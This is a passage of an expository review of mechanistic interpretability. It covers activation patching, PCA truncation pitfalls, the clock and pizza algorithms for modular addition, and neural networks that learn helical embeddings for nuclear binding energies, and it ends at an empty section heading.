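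The result needs an upper limit, which is the effect of patching in the other number's true vector. The helix in GPT-J achieved 86% of that effect on addition. The controls are those Kantamneni and Tegmark used: an equal number of principal components, a polynomial with as many terms, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers. A curve with the wrong period, such as 9 instead of 10, is a harder control than shuffling because it is as smooth as the fitted curve and has as many parameters.

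A successful patch shows that the curve's points can replace the true vectors at the numbers tested. Any other curve through the same points would also pass the test. The test also doesn't show what later layers do with the vector.

### Changing one parameter of the curve

In the most specific test, the researcher changes one parameter and predicts the new output. Suppose the fitted curve includes a circle of period 10. Rotating a number's position on that circle by 36 degrees should make the network behave as though the last digit had risen by one. More generally, rotating the position on a circle of period T by δ degrees should shift the number by Tδ/360. The predicted output is a specific wrong answer that general damage to the network would seldom produce.

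The control is a displacement of the same length in a random direction, or the same rotation in another plane of similar variance. The fitted model may also predict that some changes have no effect. For example, if the network uses only the angle, moderately enlarging the circle should not change the answer.

Changing one parameter can create a vector that belongs to no item. In the four-vector example, a quarter turn takes the vector for 0, which is (2, 0, 1), to (0, 2, 1). The first two coordinates now match the number 1, but the third still marks an even number. A network that uses the third coordinate will still output "even", while one that uses the circle will output "odd". The test is informative because these outputs differ, though a network that uses both may respond unpredictably. Kitouni and colleagues changed the parameters of their nuclear helix in this way. A successful prediction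 may still not identify the algorithm, because several could use the same angle.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Truncation that works well on familiar data can fail on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The models had to predict each closing bracket, which had to match the most recent bracket still open. They were scored only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

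The trained models appear to compute the nesting depth in the first layer. The second layer then uses the depth to find the matching bracket, by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues collected these 32-dimensional keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and computed their singular vectors. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few singular vectors and ran the rest of the model as usual.

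| Test strings | Original model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns, new choice of bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% the same predictions with only four dimensions |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect accuracy | Many predictions differ from the original's |
| Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% accuracy | With eight dimensions, fails at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeds |

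Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explain the mechanism. Those dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but not finer differences between depths. When the simplified model attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the right one. The training strings contained no depths above 10, so directions that mainly separate greater depths would have had little variance and dropped out. The variance bias described earlier could have the same effect even if the sample included deeper strings.

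A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the original generalizes.

The same problem appeared when Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character of Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005). The largest drop was for words that had already appeared in the code. Reducing one head, which seems to copy earlier text, from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on these words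 to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the new languages.

Some changes in the data caused no gap. Friedman and colleagues found none for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because other clues in real code also indicate the right bracket. With artificial commands, they found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one for longer sequences. The gaps were largest in tasks that require picking out one exact item from the context.

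An obvious remedy is to recompute the components on the new data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on artificial data at 11 levels of shift. Recomputing helped more when the old subspace was less faithful to the new data. But it requires a sample of the new data, and it can still miss important features that have low variance.

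### A patch can activate an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the output as intended even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but equals 0 for every input.

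Suppose the network runs on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and someone patches in the value from x = 5 along the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. If h′ is the hidden vector for x = 5, the patched vector is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the patch took the difference of 4 in the disconnected unit and added half of it to the dormant one, so v only appears to store the input.

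Transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere together and John then gives something to someone. The model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the feed-forward layer in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues still searched that layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that, when patched, changes the output most in the intended way. They then searched the residual stream with the same method.

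The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing its disconnected part.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
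| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer had almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but these directions stopped working without their disconnected parts.

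### The reply and what it leaves standing

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same check to the third hidden unit of the small example, which does carry the signal. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

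However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. When it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it changes the output to 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the calculation shows that it weakens their case. The rescaled check does not support Makelov and colleagues either, because the misleading direction also passes it. With one output there is only one connected direction, so the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line, and the example is too small to show whether the check works.

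Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a 50% reduction in preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% shift still matters, because three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction for the Eiffel Tower sentences came from a single pair of facts, so the search may have found a direction that merely produces the desired answer.

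The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a real part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a rotated set of hidden units, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They call it misleading only because they treat feed-forward layers and attention heads as meaningful units. Wu and colleagues see the same facts as discoveries about how a network can combine pathways that normally cancel out.

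Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence is that they found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. If a patch works in a random layer, its success is weak evidence of what the trained layer learned. Both teams found the order of the names in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' direction changed 70% of answers. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update at a token passes through it. They also recommend checking which components write to and read from the direction.

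PCA gives some protection against this failure. In the small example, all hidden vectors lie along (1, 0, 1), so the only component with any variance gives no weight to the dormant unit. A curve fitted by regression also excludes that unit, because its coefficient vectors are weighted sums of the data vectors. A search that selects directions by their effect on the output, however, can include the dormant unit. PCA's protection is incomplete because real directions are only approximately dormant, and it can fail if the patched inputs differ from those used for the PCA.

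### The circle in modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, so with p = 12 the sum of 8 and 6 is 2. In 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues found that small networks trained on this task arrange the numbers in a circle. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns to solve new ones.

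In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer uses such circles. According to the summary of their results in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), the network first memorizes answers, then forms the circuit that does the arithmetic, and finally removes the memorized answers.

The embedding of a number a in one of these circles is approximately

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

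where k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used p = 59 and found circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. With k = 17, the numbers 0 and 1 are 17 places apart, so similarity that fades with numerical distance cannot be the cause. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) instead derives the circle from the rules of addition, such as that a + b equals b + a.

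Not all networks learn a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of some other networks formed lines or three-dimensional curves.

### Two algorithms with the same circle

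Nanda and colleagues' network adds the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. It multiplies the coordinates of a and b and combines the products:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

A similar identity gives the sine. The score for each possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, which attention can perform.

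They found that networks without learned attention often use another method, the pizza algorithm, which begins by averaging the two embeddings. The sum formulas for cosine and sine are

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

Halving both gives

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The vector on the right has length 1, so the average has length |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On a 12-hour circle, w is 30 degrees. The angles for 2 and 8 differ by 180 degrees, and the cosine of half that difference is 0, so their average is at the centre. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, although the three pairs have different sums modulo 12 (10, 8 and 0).

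Other pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The average of 1 and 3 is at 60 degrees and that of 7 and 9 is at 240 degrees, both 0.87 from the centre, and both sums equal 4 modulo 12. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. To treat opposite slices alike, the network doubles the angle, using the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

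which is never off by more than 0.17. Absolute values are easy for ordinary layers to compute, so the pizza algorithm does not need multiplication. Its score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average.

Neither plotting the embeddings nor patching them distinguishes the two algorithms. The plot shows a circle for both, and if someone rotates a's position on every circle to that of a + 1, both networks should raise their answer by one. Patching would therefore show that the network uses the circles, but not how it adds.

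### Measures that separate the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. It is the cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many inputs and answers. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is close to 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients usually differ.

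Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of the score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in an ideal pizza. It is typically below 0.4 for the pizza and above 0.4 for the clock. Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify the pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock.

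| | Constant attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with first six components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

Truncation to a single circle also separates the pizza network from the clock network. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With several circles, pairs that are opposite on one are not opposite on another, so the network can use each circle to correct the others' errors. The paper gives the pizza network's accuracy with three circles as 91.4% in the main text but 99.7% in a footnote.

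With one circle isolated in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had never thought of the pizza formula might have accepted the clock formula as a good approximation. The same network had three other circles in its embeddings that achieved only 16.7% accuracy on their own. These circles are clearly visible in the components but contribute little to the answers.

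The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks near the boundary may use both algorithms, with a clock on some components and a pizza on others.

### Networks trained on other groups

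Modular addition is the operation of a cyclic group, and researchers have looked for similar algorithms in other groups. A common example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and predicts the result of applying both. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests it on the other 8,640.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the clock to these groups. In this account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying one rearrangement after the other. For one S5 network, the relevant representations accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the embeddings, which alone would have made the explanation look nearly complete, but only 59% of the variance in the output scores.

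The interventions on this network supported the account. Its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, stayed close to zero with only those representations and rose to 20.9 without them. Guessing evenly among 120 answers would give a loss of ln 120, or about 4.8. The ablated network did worse than guessing because it was confident in wrong answers, so the increase in loss overstates how much information the ablation removed.

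*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead explains such networks using subgroups. For example, among the rearrangements of four objects, the six that leave object 4 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying all six by another rearrangement gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move object 4 to position 2. In this account, the network detects which cosets its inputs belong to and needs no matrix multiplication.

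The two accounts are partly compatible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit built on finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. The group elements that take one of these vectors to another form a coset, so both accounts can fit the same network. The paper also uses compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than checking every input. This is a stricter test than a successful patch because it covers all inputs and any gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee.

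### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applied the idea of cosets to individual neurons in clock and pizza networks. In a pizza network with p = 59, the responses of neurons with k = 15 repeat every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. These evenly spaced numbers form an approximate coset. Groups of neurons with different spacings together identify the answer, much as the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The paper reports the same pattern in the clock network and presents the two algorithms as versions of one.

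*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. It grouped the neurons after the attention layer into clusters and applied PCA to each cluster as a whole. In both the clock and the pizza networks, two components explained over 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. A disc is expected when the embeddings are added, but nobody had reported one in a clock network before. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum produced a torus, a doughnut shape with a separate angle for each input.

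These findings weaken the claim that the clock network works only on the circumference of the circle, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the gradients and output scores remain. The clock and the pizza can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. Both combine several approximate cosets, but the pizza is much less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

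## A worked case on nuclear binding energies

Binding energies make a good test case because the known formula predates the networks by almost ninety years, and physicists know in detail where it fails. Since 2023, one research group has trained several related networks on nuclear data, found spirals in the embeddings each time, and given three different explanations for them.

### The mass formula term by term

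The semi-empirical mass formula treats a nucleus as a drop of dense liquid, so physicists also call it the liquid-drop formula. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (Dang, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) fits the formula's five coefficients to measured masses. The table applies the fitted values to lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Energies are in MeV, and 1 MeV is 1,000 keV.

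| Term | Fitted form | Lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15.58 A | 3,240.6 |
| Surface | −17.39 A^(2/3) | −610.5 |
| Coulomb | −0.706 Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) | −791.4 |
| Asymmetry | −22.91 (N − Z)²/A | −213.2 |
| Pairing | 12.52 δ/√A | 0.9 |
| Total | | 1,626.4 |

The volume term is proportional to A because each proton or neutron binds only to its near neighbours. Protons and neutrons at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the surface term subtracts some of that energy. The Coulomb term accounts for the repulsion between protons and is proportional to the number of proton pairs divided by the radius of the nucleus.

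The last two terms come from the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids identical particles from occupying the same quantum state. If neutrons outnumber protons, the extra neutrons must occupy higher energy levels, which weakens the binding. Two protons or two neutrons with opposite spins can share a level, which favours even numbers. The factor δ is 1 if Z and N are both even, −1 if both are odd and 0 otherwise.

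The measured binding energy of lead-208 is about 1,636.4 MeV, 10 MeV more than the liquid-drop formula gives. Protons and neutrons fill separate shells, and a nucleus is especially stable when a shell is full. This happens at the "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82, and also at 126 for neutrons. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, both magic numbers, and the formula has no term for shells.

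The volume term is twice the total binding energy of lead-208, while the pairing term is less than 0.1% of it. A component that represents pairing could therefore have very little variance, even though a network must represent pairing somewhere to predict energies to within a few hundred keV.

### The first spirals

*NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first network of the family. It takes the same inputs as the 2024 network described earlier and predicts quantities such as binding energy, charge radius and the energy needed to remove one neutron. Its root-mean-square error on held-out binding energies was 130 keV, compared with about 3 MeV for the mass formula.

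Early in training, the second principal component separated even neutron numbers from odd ones. The even numbers formed chains that broke at the magic numbers. By the end of training, the chains had become three-dimensional spirals, and the even-odd split had moved to a later component. The researchers interpreted each turn of a spiral as one shell, but said this interpretation was unfinished.

The shell structure was clear early in training because they had first subtracted the mass formula's predictions from the binding energies, which leaves mainly the shell effects that the formula lacks. Without this step, the structure was less clear early on, but the final embeddings and predictions were similar.

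### Changing the helix

Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict up to ten quantities. When they held out half the data, a network trained on all the quantities predicted each one better than a network trained on that quantity alone. The network's attention weights are fixed and equal, as in the networks that learn the pizza algorithm.

On the first three components of the embeddings, the numbers follow a spiral, to which they fitted

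r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ)u + sin(2πft + φ)v] + P t a + r_0

Here t is the proton or neutron number, R the radius, f the frequency and P the rise per step along the axis a. The unit vectors u and v span the plane of the circle, and r_0 is the starting point. The fit covers only the stretch that looked most like a helix.

They then changed one parameter at a time, ran the altered vectors through the network and plotted the predicted energy per particle. At a fixed Z, this energy normally rises and then falls as N increases, peaking at the most stable nucleus.

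- Lengthening the helix by 20% raised the whole arch and shortening it lowered the arch, much as a change in the volume term would.
- Increasing the radius by 50% made the arch sharper, and reducing it by 50% flattened it. They suggest that the radius sets the strength of the asymmetry term, which is a downward parabola in N − Z.
- Doubling the frequency produced a repeating series of arches.

These are real interventions, and the repeating arches are the best evidence among them, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. But the experiments lacked both a control with equally large changes in other directions and a measure of how closely each altered curve followed the mass formula with one changed coefficient. The appendix's statement that the full picture is "not completely clear yet" fits the evidence better than the conclusion's claim to fully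 describe the network's algorithm.

### Order and parity as signs of generalization

Kitouni and colleagues also measured two properties of the embeddings and compared them with the error on held-out nuclei. The first, orderedness, is the share of pairs of neighbouring numbers that appear in ascending order along the first component. Random vectors score about 0.5. A perfectly reversed order scores 0, so the component's sign has to be chosen before computing orderedness.

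The second, the parity split, is

R_P = 2 d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd))

where d is the average distance between embeddings. It is close to 1 if parity makes no difference. It is not very sensitive, because it uses distances over all dimensions. If one component separates even from odd perfectly but carries 5% of the variance, R_P is only about 1.05.

Both measures were higher in networks with lower held-out error, while order was unrelated to training error. However, the networks were also trained on different amounts of data, from 10% to 90% of the total, and more data could both reduce held-out error and make the embeddings more orderly. Testing whether order itself predicts generalization would require comparing networks trained on the same amount of data.

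### Matches in the last hidden layer

In the penultimate layer, Kitouni and colleagues compared each component with the five terms of the mass formula and with several later additions, including one for shell effects. They highlight three matches by cosine similarity and number the components from zero:

- **PC0** rises with both Z and N, like the volume term.
- **PC6** alternates with the parity of Z and N, like the pairing term.
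- **PC4** has a staircase pattern, like the contribution that shell theory predicts.

The text gives no similarity values for these matches, so readers have to judge them from the plots. The figures come from a single random seed, and the paper does not report whether another run also produces one component for pairing and another for shells.

The match with the volume term is the least informative, because the terms that grow with the size of the nucleus are strongly correlated and this layer has to produce the binding energy anyway.

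The other two matches are more specific, because a smooth trend has no staircase or even-odd alternation. But both patterns are present in the data, so an accurate network has to reproduce them. Zai, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling*, show how much accuracy depends on parity. Their network adds up four parts, one of which receives the parity of Z and N. Removing that part raised the error on previously known nuclei from 0.237 to 1.257 MeV and left errors in a checkerboard pattern. An accurate network must therefore represent parity in some form. The matches also show that, in the network examined here, much of the pairing pattern lies along one direction and much of the shell pattern along another.

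### Are the helices artefacts of PCA?

Kitouni and colleagues give two replies to the worry that PCA produced the shapes. First, the network keeps most of its accuracy when they discard all but a few components. So the retained components contain useful information, but smooth vectors with no helix could pass the same test, since a few slow waves would also reconstruct most of each vector.

Their second reply is that the components have richer structure than phantom oscillations, including an even-odd split. This is a good argument about the split, because smoothness alone would not place it among the leading components, but it does not settle whether the helix is an artefact. An open sequence of smoothly varying vectors produces waves with a different period on each component, whereas a helix needs two components with the same period. Several complete turns would therefore be evidence against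 an artefact, but the paper does not compare the helix with smooth random vectors.

The helix also depends on how the network is trained. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights and embeddings, the neutron numbers still formed a continuous curve but not a helix, while accuracy on held-out nuclei was roughly comparable. The result was similar across random seeds. The researchers suggest that weight decay favours a curve around the origin because a circle keeps the embeddings short while leaving enough distance between them. An accurate network does not need the helix, so the helix reflects the training penalty as well as the physics.

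The training target also matters. The helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, and the parity split was strongest when it had to predict separation energies. The mass formula explains the second result. For an element with an even number of protons and A near 120, the pairing term alternately rises and falls by 1.1 MeV with each added neutron. This change is about 0.1% of the total binding energy, but it makes neighbouring neutron separation energies, which are typically around 8 MeV, differ by about 2.3 MeV.

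### A double helix from binding energy alone

Richardson and colleagues simplified the network to predict only binding energy and trained it with a stronger weight decay of 0.1. When projected onto the first three principal components, the proton and neutron embeddings form two intertwined helices. Lines connecting the proton and neutron numbers of the most stable nuclei look like the rungs of DNA.

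Along the axis, the first component is approximately βZ for protons and βN for neutrons. Adding them and multiplying by a_V/β gives the volume term. The scale β is a compromise. Suppose one later weight w = a_V/β does the multiplication, and let s be the sum of the squares of all the proton and neutron numbers in the tables. The penalty is then

β²s + a_V²/β²

which is smallest when β⁴ = a_V²/s. A smaller β would shorten the embeddings but require a larger weight.

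Richardson and colleagues attribute the circles to the asymmetry term. Its numerator, (Z − N)², does not change when Z and N increase by the same amount, so the network can reuse one solution along the axis. They argue that weight decay makes a helix the most efficient way to do this, but they do not calculate the penalty for alternatives. The first component already contains Z and N, so a network could in principle compute (Z − N)² from it without a circle. That possibility fits the 2024 finding that networks trained without weight decay predict about as well, even though they lack a helix.

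They tested the explanation on artificial energies that contained only the volume and asymmetry terms, and paired every nucleus with its mirror image, which has Z and N swapped. The helices became nearly symmetric. The helices from real data are less regular because protons repel each other, so heavy nuclei need many extra neutrons to be stable.

As in 2024, the fit uses a selected range. The explanation uses two terms, volume and asymmetry, and the real-data plot shows only nuclei whose energies those terms describe well. The result therefore applies to that region and not to the whole nuclear chart.

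The new explanation also predicts a different shape from the 2023 explanation. If each turn is a neutron shell, the turns above 28 should span 22, 32 and 44 neutrons, the gaps between successive magic numbers. The fitted helices instead have a constant number of neutrons per turn. Richardson and colleagues say that magic numbers stood out in the earlier embeddings but not in theirs because the earlier networks also learned separation energies. Each explanation may be right for its own network, but neither holds for all networks trained on nuclei.

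### How the angles give (Z − N)²

Suppose the second and third components place a proton number at ρ(cos ωZ, sin ωZ) and a neutron number at ρ(cos ωN, sin ωN). Call the first pair of coordinates (Z_2, Z_3) and the second (N_2, N_3). The supplement of Richardson and colleagues combines them into

ξ = (Z_2 N_2 − Z_3 N_3, Z_2 N_3 + Z_3 N_2)

and says that the angle of ξ represents Z − N. But if both helices wind the same way, the first entry is

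ρ²(cos ωZ cos ωN − sin ωZ sin ωN) = ρ² cos ω(Z + N)

which depends on the sum. The difference appears if one helix winds the other way, so that a neutron number lies at ρ(cos ωN, −sin ωN). Then

ξ = ρ²(cos ω(Z − N), sin ω(Z − N))

Reversing the sign of one neutron component has the same effect, and PCA leaves signs arbitrary. The discrepancy may therefore reflect only a sign convention.

To get from the angle to a square, use the approximation

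1 − cos ω(Z − N) ≈ ω²(Z − N)²/2

The supplement gives ω as about 2π divided by the number of isotopes of an element (nuclei with the same Z and different N). In its plotted example, Z − N runs from −15 to 15, so each step is about 12 degrees and the isotopes go around the circle once. If the rotation were faster, two isotopes of the same element would share an angle.

The formula for ξ multiplies coordinates, but this network has no attention to do the multiplication. Richardson and colleagues refer to the derivation by Zhong and colleagues, which uses only sums and nonlinear layers. A simple sum already contains the difference. If both helices wind the same way, the sum of the two vectors has length

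2ρ |cos(ω(Z − N)/2)|

The same factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, but it is useful here because the sum is longest when Z = N and gets shorter as the difference between them grows. The factor also follows a parabola more closely than the cosine does, since it uses half the angle. The table shows how much of the exact parabola's fall each version reproduces with 12-degree steps.

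| Difference between Z and N | From the cosine | From the length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 68% | 91% |
| 15 | 41% | 81% |

Later layers would have to correct the remainder and divide by A. One of the paper's interventions is consistent with a sum-based method. When Richardson and colleagues multiplied the radius of both helices by a factor, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, the asymmetry term changed by the same factor. A method that multiplied the coordinates would have changed the term by the square of that factor. They report this as an equation without saying how closely the predictions followed it. The result is good evidence that the network uses the radius, but several algorithms could respond the same way.

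### A function of Z plus a function of N

Richardson and colleagues express each principal component of the last hidden layer as its contribution to the predicted energy. They write in the main text that the liquid-drop formula describes the first component well. In the supplement, they write more cautiously that the volume term dominates the first component and that the first two components together approximate the formula, apart from shell effects. On either account, the formula's terms do not appear one per component. This is the more plausible result because the terms are correlated, so PCA could not have separated them.

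The third component requires an additional term proportional to |Z − N|/A, known as the Wigner term. The later components look irregular, but most have approximately the form

F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)

with one arbitrary value for each proton number and one for each neutron number. This form fits the sum of all the later components with an error of about 0.1 MeV.

The regularity dates from 1969, when Gerald Garvey, Robert Jaffe and colleagues published relations between the masses of neighbouring nuclei. For nuclei with more neutrons than protons, one of them is

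E(Z−2, N+2) − E(Z−2, N+1) − E(Z−1, N+2) + E(Z−1, N) + E(Z, N+1) − E(Z, N) ≈ 0

Each proton number and each neutron number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any function of Z plus any function of N cancels exactly. This relation would also allow any function of A, but companion relations rule out most of those. The relation holds physically because the energy levels of single protons and neutrons barely change from one nucleus to the next.

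Richardson and colleagues call the pattern "Jaffe factorization", although it is a sum. Their acknowledgements thank Jaffe for telling them about the 1969 result, which he had worked on as an undergraduate. They say the result seems to have been forgotten until their network rediscovered it. Only the additive form can have been forgotten, because physicists kept using the relations behind it. *Combined Garvey Kelson Relations for Mass Determinations and Machine Learning* (2026) cites 1976 mass predictions based on these relations and studies of the relations from 2008, 2013 and 2014.

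The network's design also favours this form. It has separate tables for Z and N, so a function of Z plus a function of N is among the easiest things for it to learn. We therefore cannot conclude from the components alone that nuclei follow the rule.

### Testing the rule on nuclei

Richardson and colleagues tested the rule on measured energies without using the network. For 2,325 well-measured nuclei with at least 12 protons and 12 neutrons, the liquid-drop formula has an error of 3.0 MeV. They built a simple model from smooth terms, corrections near four nuclei with magic numbers of both protons and neutrons, and 249 constants, one for each value of Z and one for each value of N. Its error is 0.37 MeV. They regard WS4, which calculates the energy levels of individual protons and neutrons, as the most accurate physics model. Its error is 0.28 MeV.

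Most of the improvement over the liquid-drop model therefore does not require a neural network. But 249 constants, about one for every nine nuclei, give the fit a lot of freedom, and some of the improvement comes from the extra smooth terms. A stricter test uses the errors of WS4. If those errors are also a function of Z plus a function of N, the errors of nuclei with the same Z or the same N should be the most useful for correcting a prediction.

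Suppose WS4 has an error of 1 MeV for one proton number, another 1 MeV for one neutron number, and none for the others. The nucleus with both numbers then has an error of 2 MeV. Its four nearest neighbours share one of these numbers and have an error of 1 MeV each, so their average corrects half of the nucleus's error. The four diagonal neighbours share neither number and have no error, so their average corrects none of it. The measured errors follow the same pattern.

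| Neighbours used to correct WS4 | Remaining error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| Same Z or N, one step away | 175 |
| Diagonal, one step away | 277 |
| Same Z or N, two steps away | 186 |
| Same Z or N, one and two steps away | 160 |
| Separate Z and N corrections fitted to all neighbours within two steps | 115 |

This comparison also tests a rival formula, in which the errors are a function of A plus a function of N − Z. Each diagonal neighbour has either the same A or the same N − Z as the target, so under this formula these neighbours would have been the useful ones, but they made almost no difference.

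The last method reduced the error below 0.12 MeV, slightly better than the earlier network's 0.13 MeV on the same nuclei. The most useful thing the comparison taught about nuclei was a rule, derived from the additive pattern, that anyone can check and apply without the network. Accurate predictions alone would not have shown a physicist which neighbours matter.

The improvement over existing methods is smaller than the headline error suggests. For nuclei with at least 20 of their 24 neighbours measured, using the 1969 relations directly leaves an error of 93 keV, and the new method leaves 94 keV. The new method helps when ten or fewer neighbours are known, reducing the error from 293 keV to 207 keV. This improvement is valuable because those nuclei are closer to the unmeasured ones that astrophysicists need for studying how heavy elements form. However, 207 keV is still about twice the roughly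 100 keV they are aiming for.

By comparison, the volume, pairing and shell matches of 2024 are better seen as a test of the method, because physicists already knew the answer and learned nothing new about nuclei from them.

### The symbolic formula and two errors for one mass formula

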